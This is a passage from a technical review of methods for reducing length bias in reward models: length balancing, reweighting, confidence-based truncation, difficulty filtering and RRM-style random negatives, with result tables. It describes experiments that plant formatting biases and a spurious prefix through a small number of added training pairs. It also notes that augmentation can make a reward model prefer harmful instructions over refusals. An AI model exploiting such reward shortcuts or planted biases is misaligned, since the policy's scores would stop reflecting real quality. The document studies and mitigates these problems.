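On RLCD, by contrast, balancing barely changed the correlation. One possible cause is that the dataset was already balanced overall but not within each kind of prompt. For example, a dataset might contain 500 pairs about personal advice, in which the chosen response is longer 70% of the time, and 500 factual questions, in which it is longer 30% of the time. The chosen response is longer in exactly half of all pairs, so balancing by length difference might drop nothing. But because a reward model's scores depend on the prompt, it can still learn a bonus of 0.85 for the longer response to advice questions and an equal penalty on factual ones. If a developer then measures the correlation mostly on advice questions, it will be strongly positive.

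Wide bins can also leave an imbalance. In a 10-token bin, a pair whose chosen response is 9 tokens longer than the rejected one can count as balancing a pair whose chosen response is 1 token shorter. The difference is negligible for Stack, where responses average 236 tokens, but RLCD responses average only 45, so narrower bins, or bins based on the ratio of the two lengths, would suit RLCD better.

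Developers also measure the correlation on responses that differ from the training pairs. Singhal and colleagues sampled theirs from a policy whose RLCD responses averaged 59 tokens. Balancing removes the overall link between length and preference in the training pairs, but it doesn't determine how the reward model scores a different model's writing. A reward model trained on RLCD's deliberately unhelpful rejected responses may learn to reward answers that engage with the question. If the policy's short answers are often evasive and its longer ones are not, that reward model's scores will rise with length because the longer answers engage with the question more often. Singhal and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately, and they believe reward models remain vulnerable to easy features such as length even after balancing.

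A very small number of lopsided pairs may be enough to create a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Lists to Emojis*, using formatting rather than length. They selected 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different ratings, then deleted every pair containing the format under study, either bold text or lists. They added back a small number of pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the chosen one had the format. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs per format that also differed only in the format. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

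| Share of added pairs | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the first change for bold text could be noise, but the other changes are too large to be. Even at 0.70%, there were at most about 500 added pairs, and for lists a fifth of that number moved the preference from 51.0% to 71.5%. Doubling the share from 0.70% to 1.40% raised the preference only slightly further, to 79.5%.

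The result doesn't transfer directly to length, because the deletions had left no pairs that could contradict the added ones. A length-balanced dataset has thousands of pairs that favour the longer response and thousands that favour the shorter one. Adding 350 pairs with a longer chosen response to 50,000 balanced ones raises the best uniform length bonus only from zero to about 0.014. The experiment is more relevant to small groups of prompts within a balanced dataset, where all the pairs may favour the longer response and those favouring the shorter one may all belong to other kinds of prompts.

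With every bold response removed from the training pairs, the reward model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. That is only about two standard errors above 50%, but a remaining preference would not be surprising, since the language model it started from already wrote bold text often. A starting model could also prefer longer responses, and balancing the pairs by length removes only the length preference that the pairs would have added.

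### Partial balancing, reweighting and matching

Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a milder form of balancing to train the small reward models that selected their DPO data. They divided the pairs into those whose chosen response was at least as long as the rejected one, with share f⁺, and those whose chosen response was shorter, with share f⁻. They then sampled the first group in the proportion

e^(f⁺/τ) / (e^(f⁺/τ) + e^(f⁻/τ))

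where τ is a temperature that sets the strength of the correction. With a 60–40 split, a τ of 10 gives 50.5% and a τ of 1 gives 55%. At 0.5 the split hardly changes, and at 0.1 the share rises to 88%, so a low temperature makes the imbalance worse. The formula also ignores the size of the length differences.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues combined the balanced sampling with a length penalty in the loss. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained on the selected data had a win rate of 13.8% with both corrections and 11.7% when they kept the sampling but removed the penalty. Training on all the data gave 9.3%. In another comparison, removing both corrections together also worsened performance. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the balanced sampling, so how much it helped is unclear. They also measure the final policy rather than the reward model's accuracy or length correlation.

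Reweighting keeps every pair. In the bin with 300 pairs against 200, weighting each of the 300 by 0.83 and each of the 200 by 1.25 makes both sides count as 250. A standard estimate of the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 480 pairs, compared with the 400 left after dropping. The advantage shrinks in lopsided bins. With 30 pairs against 2, each of the two rare pairs would need a weight of 8, and one wrong label among them would have a large effect. Capping the weights limits this effect but leaves some imbalance. Reweighting shifts the log-odds by the same amount as dropping pairs, so it can overcorrect just as easily.

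Wang and colleagues weighted the training pairs using a method called patterning, which doesn't take length into account. They start with a trained reward model and sample many slightly different versions of its parameters. For each training pair, they check whether the versions that fit it better also have a lower loss on the Easy, Normal or Hard pairs of RM-Bench. They use these relationships to calculate weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, then retrain the model. These weights produced the RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 results described earlier. As a side effect, performance collapsed on safety prompts that the model should have answered, which they traced to a small class of training pairs. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also reduced the bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions, and to some extent in a Llama model, so a developer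 may not have to repeat the calculation for each model.

Matching addresses uneven prompt types by balancing separately within each data source or type of prompt, so that a pair about personal advice can cancel only another pair about personal advice. In the earlier example, this would keep 300 of the 500 pairs of each type, or 600 of the 1,000, whereas balancing the whole set at once could keep all 1,000. Keeping only pairs of nearly equal length is stricter. It removes length as a clue, but the model then trains on no pairs with large length differences, so its scores for such pairs depend on the starting model. With datasets such as UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, a developer can often choose a different pair for a prompt instead of dropping the prompt.

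Adding pairs can also balance the data. In the data for *RRM* (2024), a training method that augments preference pairs, the chosen response was originally longer in about 60% of pairs. After the additions, each length bin had a more even mix of chosen and rejected responses, and the average chosen response was slightly shorter than the average rejected one. An even mix in each bin is a weaker condition than symmetric length differences within pairs. For example, if the chosen responses in three pairs have 20, 30 and 10 tokens and the corresponding rejected ones have 10, 20 and 30, each length appears once among the chosen responses and once among the rejected ones, but the chosen response is longer in two of the three pairs.

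Balancing training pairs by length does not directly balance their formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues analysed a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena and found lists in 38.8% of preferred responses, compared with 31.7% of the others. They also tested OffsetBias, a version of the FsfairX reward model retrained on data meant to reduce several biases. Its preference for bold text was weaker than the original's (77.5% against 95.5%), but its preference for lists was stronger (84% against 68.5%). The retraining did not target formatting. A length-balanced model could also shift towards lists, so lists and bold text are worth counting before and after balancing.

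Filtering the pairs by other criteria can undo the length balance. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) tested three methods that estimate the value of training examples, using each to select 10% of a pool of human preference pairs. The chosen response was shorter in 40.3% of the full pool, 39.9% of a random selection, 45.3% of the pairs selected by TRAK, 57.2% of those selected with influence functions and 80.6% of those selected by TracIn. Without length corrections, the selection of Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead skewed towards pairs whose chosen response was much longer. Length balancing should therefore come after any other filtering, with a new histogram of the length differences to confirm that it worked.

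## Dropping training pairs by model confidence

Confidence-based truncation drops training pairs based on the score margins an earlier reward model gave them, rather than on the lengths of the two responses, as length balancing does. Singhal and colleagues tried it because they suspected that a limited set of easy pairs was teaching their models to prefer longer responses. If they were right, dropping those pairs might weaken the bias and leave the rest of the data intact. But all three of their models lost accuracy and kept a clearly positive length correlation.

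### Sorting examples by how a model learns them

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) proposed sorting training examples by how a model's predictions on them change during training. They trained a text classifier for several passes over the data and, after each pass, recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label. They call the mean of these probabilities confidence and their standard deviation variability. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard ones have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous ones have high variability.

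They then trained new classifiers on a third of the data at a time. On WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank questions that test common sense, the results were:

| Training data | Validation accuracy | Accuracy on a separately collected test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Most confident third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

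Training on the third of examples the model was most confident about worked worse than training on a random third, which suggests that a model learns relatively little from easy examples. But it still needs some of them. When Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the most ambiguous 17% or less of the data, accuracy fell to chance. Replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples was enough to make training work again.

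They also found that hard examples are often mislabelled. They built a detector that flags likely mislabelled examples using only the model's confidence, then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged WinoGrande questions by hand. Among the flagged questions, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. Dropping easy examples therefore raises the share of wrong labels in the remaining data.

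### What the margins showed

Singhal and colleagues adapted the method to reward models by replacing the probability of the correct label with the margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. They trained a reward model for five passes and computed the mean and variance of each pair's margin from the second pass on. For example, a pair with margins of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0125. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 0.25 gives the chosen response a 0.56 probability of being preferred, so the model has barely learned to rank this pair. A negative mean indicates that the model scored the rejected response higher on average.

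Most means were close to zero. The chosen response was mostly the longer one in pairs with a large positive mean and mostly the shorter one in pairs with a large negative mean, which the model confidently got wrong. Length thus accounted for most of the model's confident predictions, whether or not they matched the labels.

WebGPT's mean margins were spread almost evenly above and below zero. On Stack and RLCD, by contrast, pairs whose margins varied more during training tended to have positive means, which Singhal and colleagues took as a sign that the models could learn some correct features there.

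These patterns suggested that a few easy pairs might cause the shortcut. If the content of most pairs is too subtle or noisy for the model, their updates push its parameters in inconsistent directions and largely cancel out. Pairs in which the longer response is clearly the chosen one all push in the same direction, so the model would learn a length bonus from them and apply it to every other pair.

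However, the margins would look much the same if the bias came from the whole dataset. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, at 0.01 points per token. A pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer gets a margin of 1, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter gets −1, and a pair with a difference of 5 tokens gets 0.05 or −0.05. Every confident prediction favors the longer response, whichever pairs the model learned the bias from. The margins can therefore identify the pairs most affected by the bias, but not the ones that caused it.

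### Which pairs the truncation kept

To test the idea, Singhal and colleagues set thresholds on the mean margin that kept about half of the pairs, then trained a new reward model on that half. They define the kept pairs as those with a mean margin below θ₁ and above θ₂, but they report results for θ₁ lower than θ₂, so no pair can meet both conditions.

If "and" should be "or", Singhal and colleagues kept the two extremes and cut the middle. If they swapped the inequalities, they kept the middle, which agrees with their description of the subset as central. In their July 2024 revision, they describe the method as training on low-confidence examples. This could also mean the middle, or the half with the lowest means, including the strongly negative ones. An appendix includes plots for RLCD with the central section removed and with the upper section removed.

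The choice makes a large difference to the length balance of the remaining data. Take 1,000 pairs in which the chosen response is longer in 600 and shorter in 400, and suppose that half of each group has a large length difference. If the first reward model scores by length alone, the options leave these pairs:

| Pairs kept | Chosen longer | Chosen shorter | Length-rule agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
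| All | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Middle half (small margins) | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Both extremes (large margins) | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Lowest half by signed margin | 100 | 400 | 20% |

Keeping the middle or the extremes doesn't change length-rule agreement. Keeping the lowest half reverses the imbalance, and a model trained on it would probably favour shorter responses. Real margins also depend on content and on how well the model has memorised each pair, so the shift would be smaller in practice. It should still be visible on WebGPT, where the first model's scores had a length correlation of 0.72.

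The retrained WebGPT model had a length correlation of 0.67, so Singhal and colleagues probably didn't keep the lowest half. The middle fits their wording best, but the results don't rule out the extremes. For repeating the experiment, their released code is a better source for the selection rule than the text. The size of the subset is clear, and the results are the same in both versions of the paper.

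### Accuracy and length correlation after truncation

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 58.8% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Stack | 70% | 59.5% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| RLCD | 80% | 77.2% | 0.67 | 0.57 |

On WebGPT and RLCD, truncation lowered accuracy by almost three points and changed the length correlation only slightly. On Stack, it cut the correlation by almost half, but accuracy fell by 10.5 points to 59.5%, about the same as the length rule would get (59.6%).

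Losing the length shortcut can't explain the whole drop in accuracy on Stack. By the rough calculation used for length balancing, a model that ignored length but judged content as well as before would be 62.9% accurate. The truncated model was 3.4 points below that, with a standard error of about 0.5 points on 10,000 test pairs, even though its scores still correlated somewhat with length. It had most likely become worse at judging content, and having only half the data may also have contributed.

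On Stack, balancing gave higher accuracy than truncation and almost no length correlation. On RLCD, truncation did better on both measures, but its length correlation was still strong at 0.57.

### Why removing the easy pairs didn't help

Singhal and colleagues retrained on truncated versions of RLCD and plotted the margins again. After they removed the upper section, which contained the easy pairs, the remaining margins clustered closer to zero and varied less during training. The plot then resembled the one for WebGPT, the dataset from which their model had learned least. The easy pairs had apparently taught the model something useful about content as well as length, and removing them did not make the remaining pairs any clearer.

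Removing the central section, by contrast, did not change the plot's shape. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the model tended to learn the length correlation even from the small amount of data left. This can happen in the 1,000-pair example if the longer response is chosen 60% of the time among both the confident and the unconfident pairs. The model can then learn the same length bonus from either group, and no small set of pairs is responsible for it. Singhal and colleagues report that other truncation strategies made no notable difference either.

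Preference data are also a harder case than the datasets for which Swayamdipta and colleagues designed the method, because preference labels are less consistent. Their detector flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 questions as likely errors. In the preference dataset UltraFeedback, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the preference on one aspect of quality explicitly conflicted with the overall preference in almost 30% of examples. Not all of these are errors, but a pair on which the criteria disagree is likely to have a small margin. A truncation that keeps small margins would then keep many of the pairs with the least reliable labels.

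The two methods also select on different quantities. The best results in *Dataset Cartography* came from examples with high variability, where the classifier kept changing its prediction. Singhal and colleagues measured variance but set their thresholds on the mean. A pair whose margin stays close to zero and a pair whose margin swings between −1 and 1 both have a mean near zero, but only the second is ambiguous in the sense used in *Dataset Cartography*. Selecting by variance would test that paper's idea more closely.

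### Filtering by difficulty in later work

Papers since 2023 have again filtered preference pairs by margin, usually to reduce computation or remove bad labels. Most measure accuracy or the quality of a trained policy, so they provide more evidence about which pairs a developer can drop without much loss in performance than about length bias.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained Gemma-2-2B reward models on only the hardest 10% of pairs in each dataset. They measured difficulty with two versions of a language model, one from before preference training and one from after. A response's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the trained version is to write it than the earlier version. A pair's gap is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and computing it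 takes four model evaluations. The hardest pairs are those with the lowest gaps. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Lowest-gap 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 70.1% | 68.8% | 70.6% |
| Skywork | 78.1% | 71.9% | 75.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| RLHFlow | 75.6% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

The lowest-gap pairs beat a random selection of the same size on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but beat the full dataset only on SHP. The averages also don't show a trade-off on Skywork. Training on the selected tenth instead of all the data raised accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs from 68.9% to 77.9%, but lowered accuracy on its reasoning pairs from 83.5% to 61.4%, slightly below the result for a random tenth.

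Qi and colleagues justify the selection by gradient size. Among pairs with a positive gap, the gradient is largest when the gap is near zero. But Qi and colleagues rank by the signed gap, so pairs with a negative gap come first. If the measuring model disagreed with 15% of the labels, the lowest 10% would all be pairs on which it disagreed. Some of these would be hard pairs with correct labels, and others would be labelling errors, which the paper describes as undesirable.

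A signed ranking can also act as a hidden length correction. The implicit reward is a sum over a response's tokens, so its size can grow with length. If the measuring model gives long responses higher implicit rewards, pairs whose chosen response is shorter will tend to have low gaps. Qi and colleagues report that the method also works without length normalisation and that a further experiment ruled out length alone as the explanation. Those checks address why the selection works, but they don't show whether the resulting reward model depends less on length, and RewardBench accuracy doesn't measure that either.

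*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found the opposite pattern when training policies with DPO. It split UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. The group with the largest differences gave the best win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length adjustment, and the group with the smallest differences gave the worst.

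The two findings are compatible because they rest on different definitions of a hard pair. A small rating difference means that the annotator, a language model, rated the responses almost equally, so the label may be close to arbitrary. When the implicit reward gap is small or negative, the measuring model did not score the chosen response clearly above the rejected one, even if the chosen response is clearly better. Singhal and colleagues' margins are of the second kind, although they came from the reward model's own training run, not from a separate model that had already learned human preferences.

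Moderate filtering appears to make little difference. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scores responses against a list of requirements and trains a policy on the resulting pairs. Dropping the 20% or 40% of pairs with the smallest score differences barely changed performance on two tests of instruction following, however the researchers measured the difference. When they dropped 90%, performance collapsed on both tests, which they took as evidence that some of the harder pairs are worth keeping. Since Qi and colleagues did well with 10% of their data, which pairs are kept seems to matter more than how many.

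### Filtering out suspected label errors

A large negative margin may also mean that the label is wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several open preference datasets with an independent reward model and found that, in most task categories, the model's preference contradicted a non-negligible share of the labels. The paper recommends using such scores to filter out noisy or redundant pairs. How well this works depends on the reward model. If it has a length bias, it will contradict the label most often when the chosen response is short, and filtering by its scores will remove the pairs that could have taught a new model not to favour length.

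Liu and colleagues addressed part of this problem by requiring agreement between two reward models. They kept a pair when both models agreed with its label and swapped the chosen and rejected responses when both disagreed. They then compared the decisions with human judgements:

| Models used for filtering | Human agreement on kept pairs | Human agreement on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model | 69% | 57% |
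| Two models in agreement | 86% | 92% |

At 57%, swapping 100 labels corrects 57 and makes 43 wrong, a net gain of 14. At 92%, the net gain is 84. Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter reduces systematic biases and doesn't simply learn style preferences. The figures are good evidence that the filter corrects labels, but weaker evidence that it reduces length bias, because human annotators can favour longer responses too. If both models and the annotators share this bias, they will agree on a wrong label. Splitting the agreement rates by which response is longer would help reveal this.

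Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed their selection method to account for this risk, arguing that length bias in the small reward models that score the pairs would distort the selection. Besides balancing those models' training data, they subtract a fixed amount per token of length difference from every estimated margin. For example, if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the estimated margin is 0.8 and the deduction is 0.005 per token, the corrected margin is 0.3. The right deduction depends on how much of the length effect is bias, so a developer has to choose it as carefully as a length penalty on the final scores.

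Confidence filters are also useful for data that a developer has generated, and RRM applies one to the pairs it adds. In either case, a developer can easily measure the filter's effect on length before retraining, by comparing length-rule agreement and the histogram of length differences among the kept pairs, the dropped pairs and a random selection of the same size. If the kept pairs lean further towards long chosen responses than the random ones, the filter is likely to strengthen the length bias. If they lean heavily towards short ones, the new reward model may learn to penalise length.

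## Adding random responses as negatives

Singhal and colleagues found that length balancing and confidence-based truncation, which both remove preference pairs, lowered accuracy on all three datasets they tested. They also tried adding pairs in which the preferred response was written for the prompt and the rejected response, a random negative, was written for a different one. This reduced the length correlation on every dataset without lowering accuracy, although the correlation stayed clearly positive. *RRM* later expanded this idea into a larger method and gave a causal argument for it, and two other groups have since rerun that method.

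### Pairing a prompt with another prompt's response

Singhal and colleagues call their version random pairing. It takes three steps:

1. Take a prompt and its own rejected response from the training data.
2. Draw a chosen response at random from a different prompt.
3. Label the prompt's own response as chosen and the other one as rejected.

Suppose one prompt asks why the sky is blue and has a clumsy but relevant rejected response, while another asks how to poach an egg and has an excellent chosen response. The new pair uses the sky prompt, with the clumsy answer labeled as preferred and the egg recipe as rejected. Such labels are usually right, because a weak answer to a question is more useful than a good answer to a different one. They also require no raters or new text. Singhal and colleagues enlarged each dataset by 25%, adding about 4,500 pairs to WebGPT, 10,000 to RLCD and 25,000 to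 Stack. Adding 50% gave similar patterns.

Random pairing changes the length balance of the data, although it wasn't designed to. The winner in each added pair comes from the original data's rejected responses, which tend to be shorter, and the loser comes from the chosen responses, so the shorter response should win more often than not.

On RLCD, the chosen response is the longer one in 63.1% of the original pairs. Singhal and colleagues give no such figure for the added pairs, so assume that it is 40%. With 25 added pairs for every 100 original ones, length-rule agreement in the mix is

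(100 × 63.1% + 25 × 40%) / 125 = 58.5%

With 50 added pairs, the share would be 55.4%, and an even split would require 131 added pairs. The actual share among the added pairs may be closer to 50% on datasets where length depends mostly on the question, because the two responses in each pair answer different questions.

The change from 63.1% to 58.5% probably overstates the effect on training. A reward model can get the added pairs right by checking whether the response fits the prompt, and once it does so by a wide margin, those pairs have almost no influence on its parameters. The earlier toy model, which adds a fixed bonus to the longer response's score, can illustrate this if it also adds a bonus to the on-topic response. On the original RLCD pairs alone, the length bonus with the lowest loss is 0.54. On the mix, it depends on how much relevance the model has already learned:

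| Bonus for the on-topic response | Best bonus for the longer response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| Very large | 0.54 |

The added pairs thus work against the length bonus mainly early in training, before the model has learned to recognise relevance.

The training margins that Singhal and colleagues plotted for WebGPT fit this account. The added pairs formed a separate group with high margins, while the original pairs stayed roughly where they had been, mostly near zero. However, more of the original pairs whose margins varied during training now had positive mean margins, so the model may have learned a little more from them than before.

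### Accuracy and length correlation after random pairing

| Dataset | Test pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Standard error | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 1,600 | 61.5% | 62.5% | 1.2 points | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Stack | 10,000 | 70% | 72.6% | 0.5 points | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| RLCD | about 2,600 | 80% | 80% | 0.8 points | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The standard errors follow from the sizes of the test sets and apply to each accuracy separately. The standard error of the difference between two models is up to about 1.4 times as large. The gain of 1 point on WebGPT is therefore well within noise, while the gain of 2.6 points on Stack is about four standard errors. The RLCD result is compatible with no change, or with a gain or loss of up to about two points. Differences between training runs could add to these errors, and Singhal and colleagues report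 one figure per dataset.

The drops in length correlation are much too large to be sampling noise, but they are harder to interpret. If the models trained with random negatives had stopped using length and judged content only as well as before, they would have scored six to ten points lower, by the rough calculation used for length balancing. Either they still used length on many test pairs, or they gained about as much from judging content better as they lost by no longer using length. Measuring accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred response is longer and pairs where it is shorter would help show which explanation is right.

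A length correlation can also fall while the reward for each extra token stays the same. If length is unrelated to everything else that affects the score, the squared correlation is the share of score variance due to length. On WebGPT, that share fell from 52% to 12%. The same fall would occur if the length bonus were unchanged and the standard deviation of the other influences on the score rose to 2.8 times its earlier value. The factor is 1.7 on Stack and 1.9 on RLCD.

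Some of this could have happened, because the new pairs teach the reward model to give relevance a lot of weight. However, a policy's responses to one prompt are mostly on topic, so their relevance can't vary much. The distinction matters for PPO because a policy could still gain as much reward from each extra token as before. Measuring the slope of reward against length would show whether it does.

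### How RRM builds its training set

Random pairing uses only one kind of added pair, in which a prompt's rejected response beats another prompt's chosen one. *RRM*, from researchers mainly at Google DeepMind, uses more combinations and adds tied pairs:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt and its two responses sit beside two other prompts and their four responses.
2. Keep the original prompt and pair up the six responses in every possible way. This gives the original pair and 14 new ones.
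3. In the eight new pairs with one on-topic response, label that response as the winner.
4. In the six new pairs with no on-topic response, label the result as a tie.

The paper illustrates this with questions about computing acronyms. For the question of what RAM stands for, the chosen response is "Random Access Memory" and the rejected response is "Royal Air Maroc". Two other prompts, about CPU and GPU, supply the responses "Central Processing Unit" and "Graphical Processing Unit". As answers to the RAM question, "Random Access Memory" beats "Central Processing Unit", which ties with "Graphical Processing Unit".

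The same rules also rank "Royal Air Maroc", an airline, above "Central Processing Unit", although it is no better an answer to the question. *RRM* assumes that rejected responses are still acceptable because a language model usually wrote them in reply to the prompt. This is reasonable when the rejected response is merely weaker than the chosen one, but less so when it is wrong or harmful.

The model in these experiments also differs from an ordinary reward model. It started from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and reads a prompt with both responses at once. It then outputs a probability that response A is the better one, so a tie simply has a target of 0.5. A Bradley-Terry model can learn from ties too, with the loss

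−½ × [log P(first beats second) + log P(second beats first)]

This loss is lowest when both responses have the same score. Another option is to penalise the squared difference between the scores. At a margin of 4, the slope of the first loss is about 0.48 and the slope of the second is 8, so the squared penalty pushes much harder on the off-topic pairs that the model separates most.

Creating fourteen new pairs for each of the 700,000 original ones would produce 9.8 million, most of them too easy for the model to learn much from. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary model on the original pairs, ran it on a random half of the new ones, and kept those where its probability differed from the target by at least 0.2. For example, they would keep a pair if this first model gave the on-topic response a 0.75 probability of winning, but drop it at 0.9. They would keep a tie if the model gave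 either response a probability of at least 0.7.

The final training set had 2.4 million pairs. About 1.7 million were new, or 35% of the pairs that the first model had checked. Many of the new pairs are probably ties, since training a model only to pick winners doesn't teach it to give two off-topic responses equal chances of winning. These ties are useful because a strong preference between two off-topic responses must come mostly from features such as length, formatting or fluency.

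The filter probably also explains the change in length balance. In the final training set, winners were slightly shorter than losers on average. Without the filter, they should have been somewhat longer, because the chosen response is usually longer in the original pairs, and the eight new pairs with a winner are neutral in length. Across the whole dataset, each response appears in those new pairs four times as a winner and four times as a loser. A first model biased towards long responses makes more mistakes when the off-topic response is longer. The filter keeps the pairs the model gets wrong, so winners tend to be shorter in the new pairs that remain.

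Several of the current reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise padded answers. If the first model is a newer one with this bias, it will make more mistakes when the off-topic response is shorter, so the winning response will tend to be the longer one in the pairs that the filter keeps.

### RewardBench results and two replications

*RRM* compares the ordinary model with the one trained on the enlarged dataset, using the four categories of RewardBench:

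| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.77% | 51.54% | 78.54% | 94.58% | 80.61% |
| Trained with random negatives and ties | 96.51% | 65.57% | 83.90% | 90.62% | 84.15% |

The average rose by 3.5 points, mostly because of a 14-point gain on Chat Hard, where the ordinary model had done little better than chance. Part of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, whose rejected responses include polished answers to a similar but different instruction. Training a model to reject off-topic responses teaches it a simpler version of that task. The gain is therefore good evidence that the model's scores depend more on the prompt, and weaker evidence that they depend less on length.

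Reasoning fell by 4 points. *RRM* suggests that maths and coding pairs are less affected by artifacts such as length and format, but that would better explain a lack of improvement than a loss. Another possibility is that the new pairs, which outnumber the original ones by more than two to one, left the model with too little training in telling correct solutions from nearly correct ones.

Two other groups have trained models this way to compare them with their own methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used the UltraFeedback dataset and three starting models, each trained both as a pairwise model and as a Bradley-Terry model. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on a random tenth of the 700,000 pairs in the original experiments and applied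 the squared penalty to ties. The table shows the change in RewardBench accuracy, in points, from adding random negatives and ties.

| Experiment | Model | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RRM* | Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | +3.5 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| *RRM* | Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | +1.2 | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | +1.3 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
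| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | +4.3 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | +3.9 | +12.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | +5.5 | +13.4 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | +12.5 | +10.4 | +5.6 | +32.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | +1.4 | +11.1 | −0.1 | −5.9 |
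| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | +1.3 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 0.0 | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |

Chat Hard accuracy rose in all ten comparisons, and average accuracy never fell. This is fairly strong evidence that random negatives don't reduce accuracy, especially since researchers have little reason to tune a rival method well. The 32.6-point gain on Reasoning deserves less weight than the other gains because the uncorrected model scored only 46.7% there and apparently learned very little.

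In the original result, correction raised the Safety score from 78.5% to 83.9% and lowered the Reasoning score from 94.6% to 90.6%. Lu and colleagues found the reverse for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with Safety falling from 89.7% to 81.0% and Reasoning rising from 82.9% to 91.4%. Most of the disagreement comes from the starting points, since the uncorrected models' scores were much further apart than the corrected models' scores.

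*RRM* warns of a possible cause of the losses on Safety. Suppose a prompt asks for help with a burglary, and the chosen response is a refusal while the rejected one gives instructions. In an added pair, the instructions are labeled as better than a response from another prompt because they are on topic. If that other response is a refusal of a different harmful request, the label teaches the model to prefer burglary instructions to a refusal that would also have suited this prompt. Tied pairs cause a related problem when they give a safe response and an unsafe one the same score.

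*RRM* proposes using a separate safety model to remove added pairs with unsafe winners, or using a language model to check the labels against written rules. Leaving safety prompts out of the augmentation would be simpler. Random pairing is even more likely to add unsafe winners, because all of its winners are originally rejected responses, but Singhal and colleagues applied it only to helpfulness data.

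Srivastava and colleagues also measured accuracy after edits that preserve a response's meaning, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. They used their own reconstruction of reWordBench, a benchmark its developers had not released. In one comparison using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the edits lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 80.6% to 60.0%. Accuracy for the model trained with random negatives and ties fell from 82.5% to 64.7%, which is a somewhat smaller drop but still more than a fifth of its original accuracy.

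None of these experiments measured the length correlation of a model trained on random negatives and ties. *RRM* reports the lengths of its training responses and of its policies' responses, but no correlation between length and reward. The correlation is less convenient to compute for a pairwise model because it doesn't score responses individually. A developer could still sample eight responses to a prompt, average each one's probability of beating the other seven, and correlate those averages with length.

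*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares several length corrections by the correlation between score and length, but it doesn't include random negatives. Its lowest correlation on RM-Bench was 0.468, which isn't directly comparable with the 0.35 to 0.43 that Singhal and colleagues found, because response lengths in RM-Bench vary by design. The results on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD therefore remain the main direct evidence that random negatives lower the length correlation, and they come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

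### The planted-prefix test

It is hard to tell how much of a model's preference for longer responses is a mistake. *RRM* avoids this difficulty by adding a phrase unrelated to quality, "Sure, here is the response:", to the start of 10% of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones. It then uses the altered data to train two models, an ordinary one and one with random negatives and ties.

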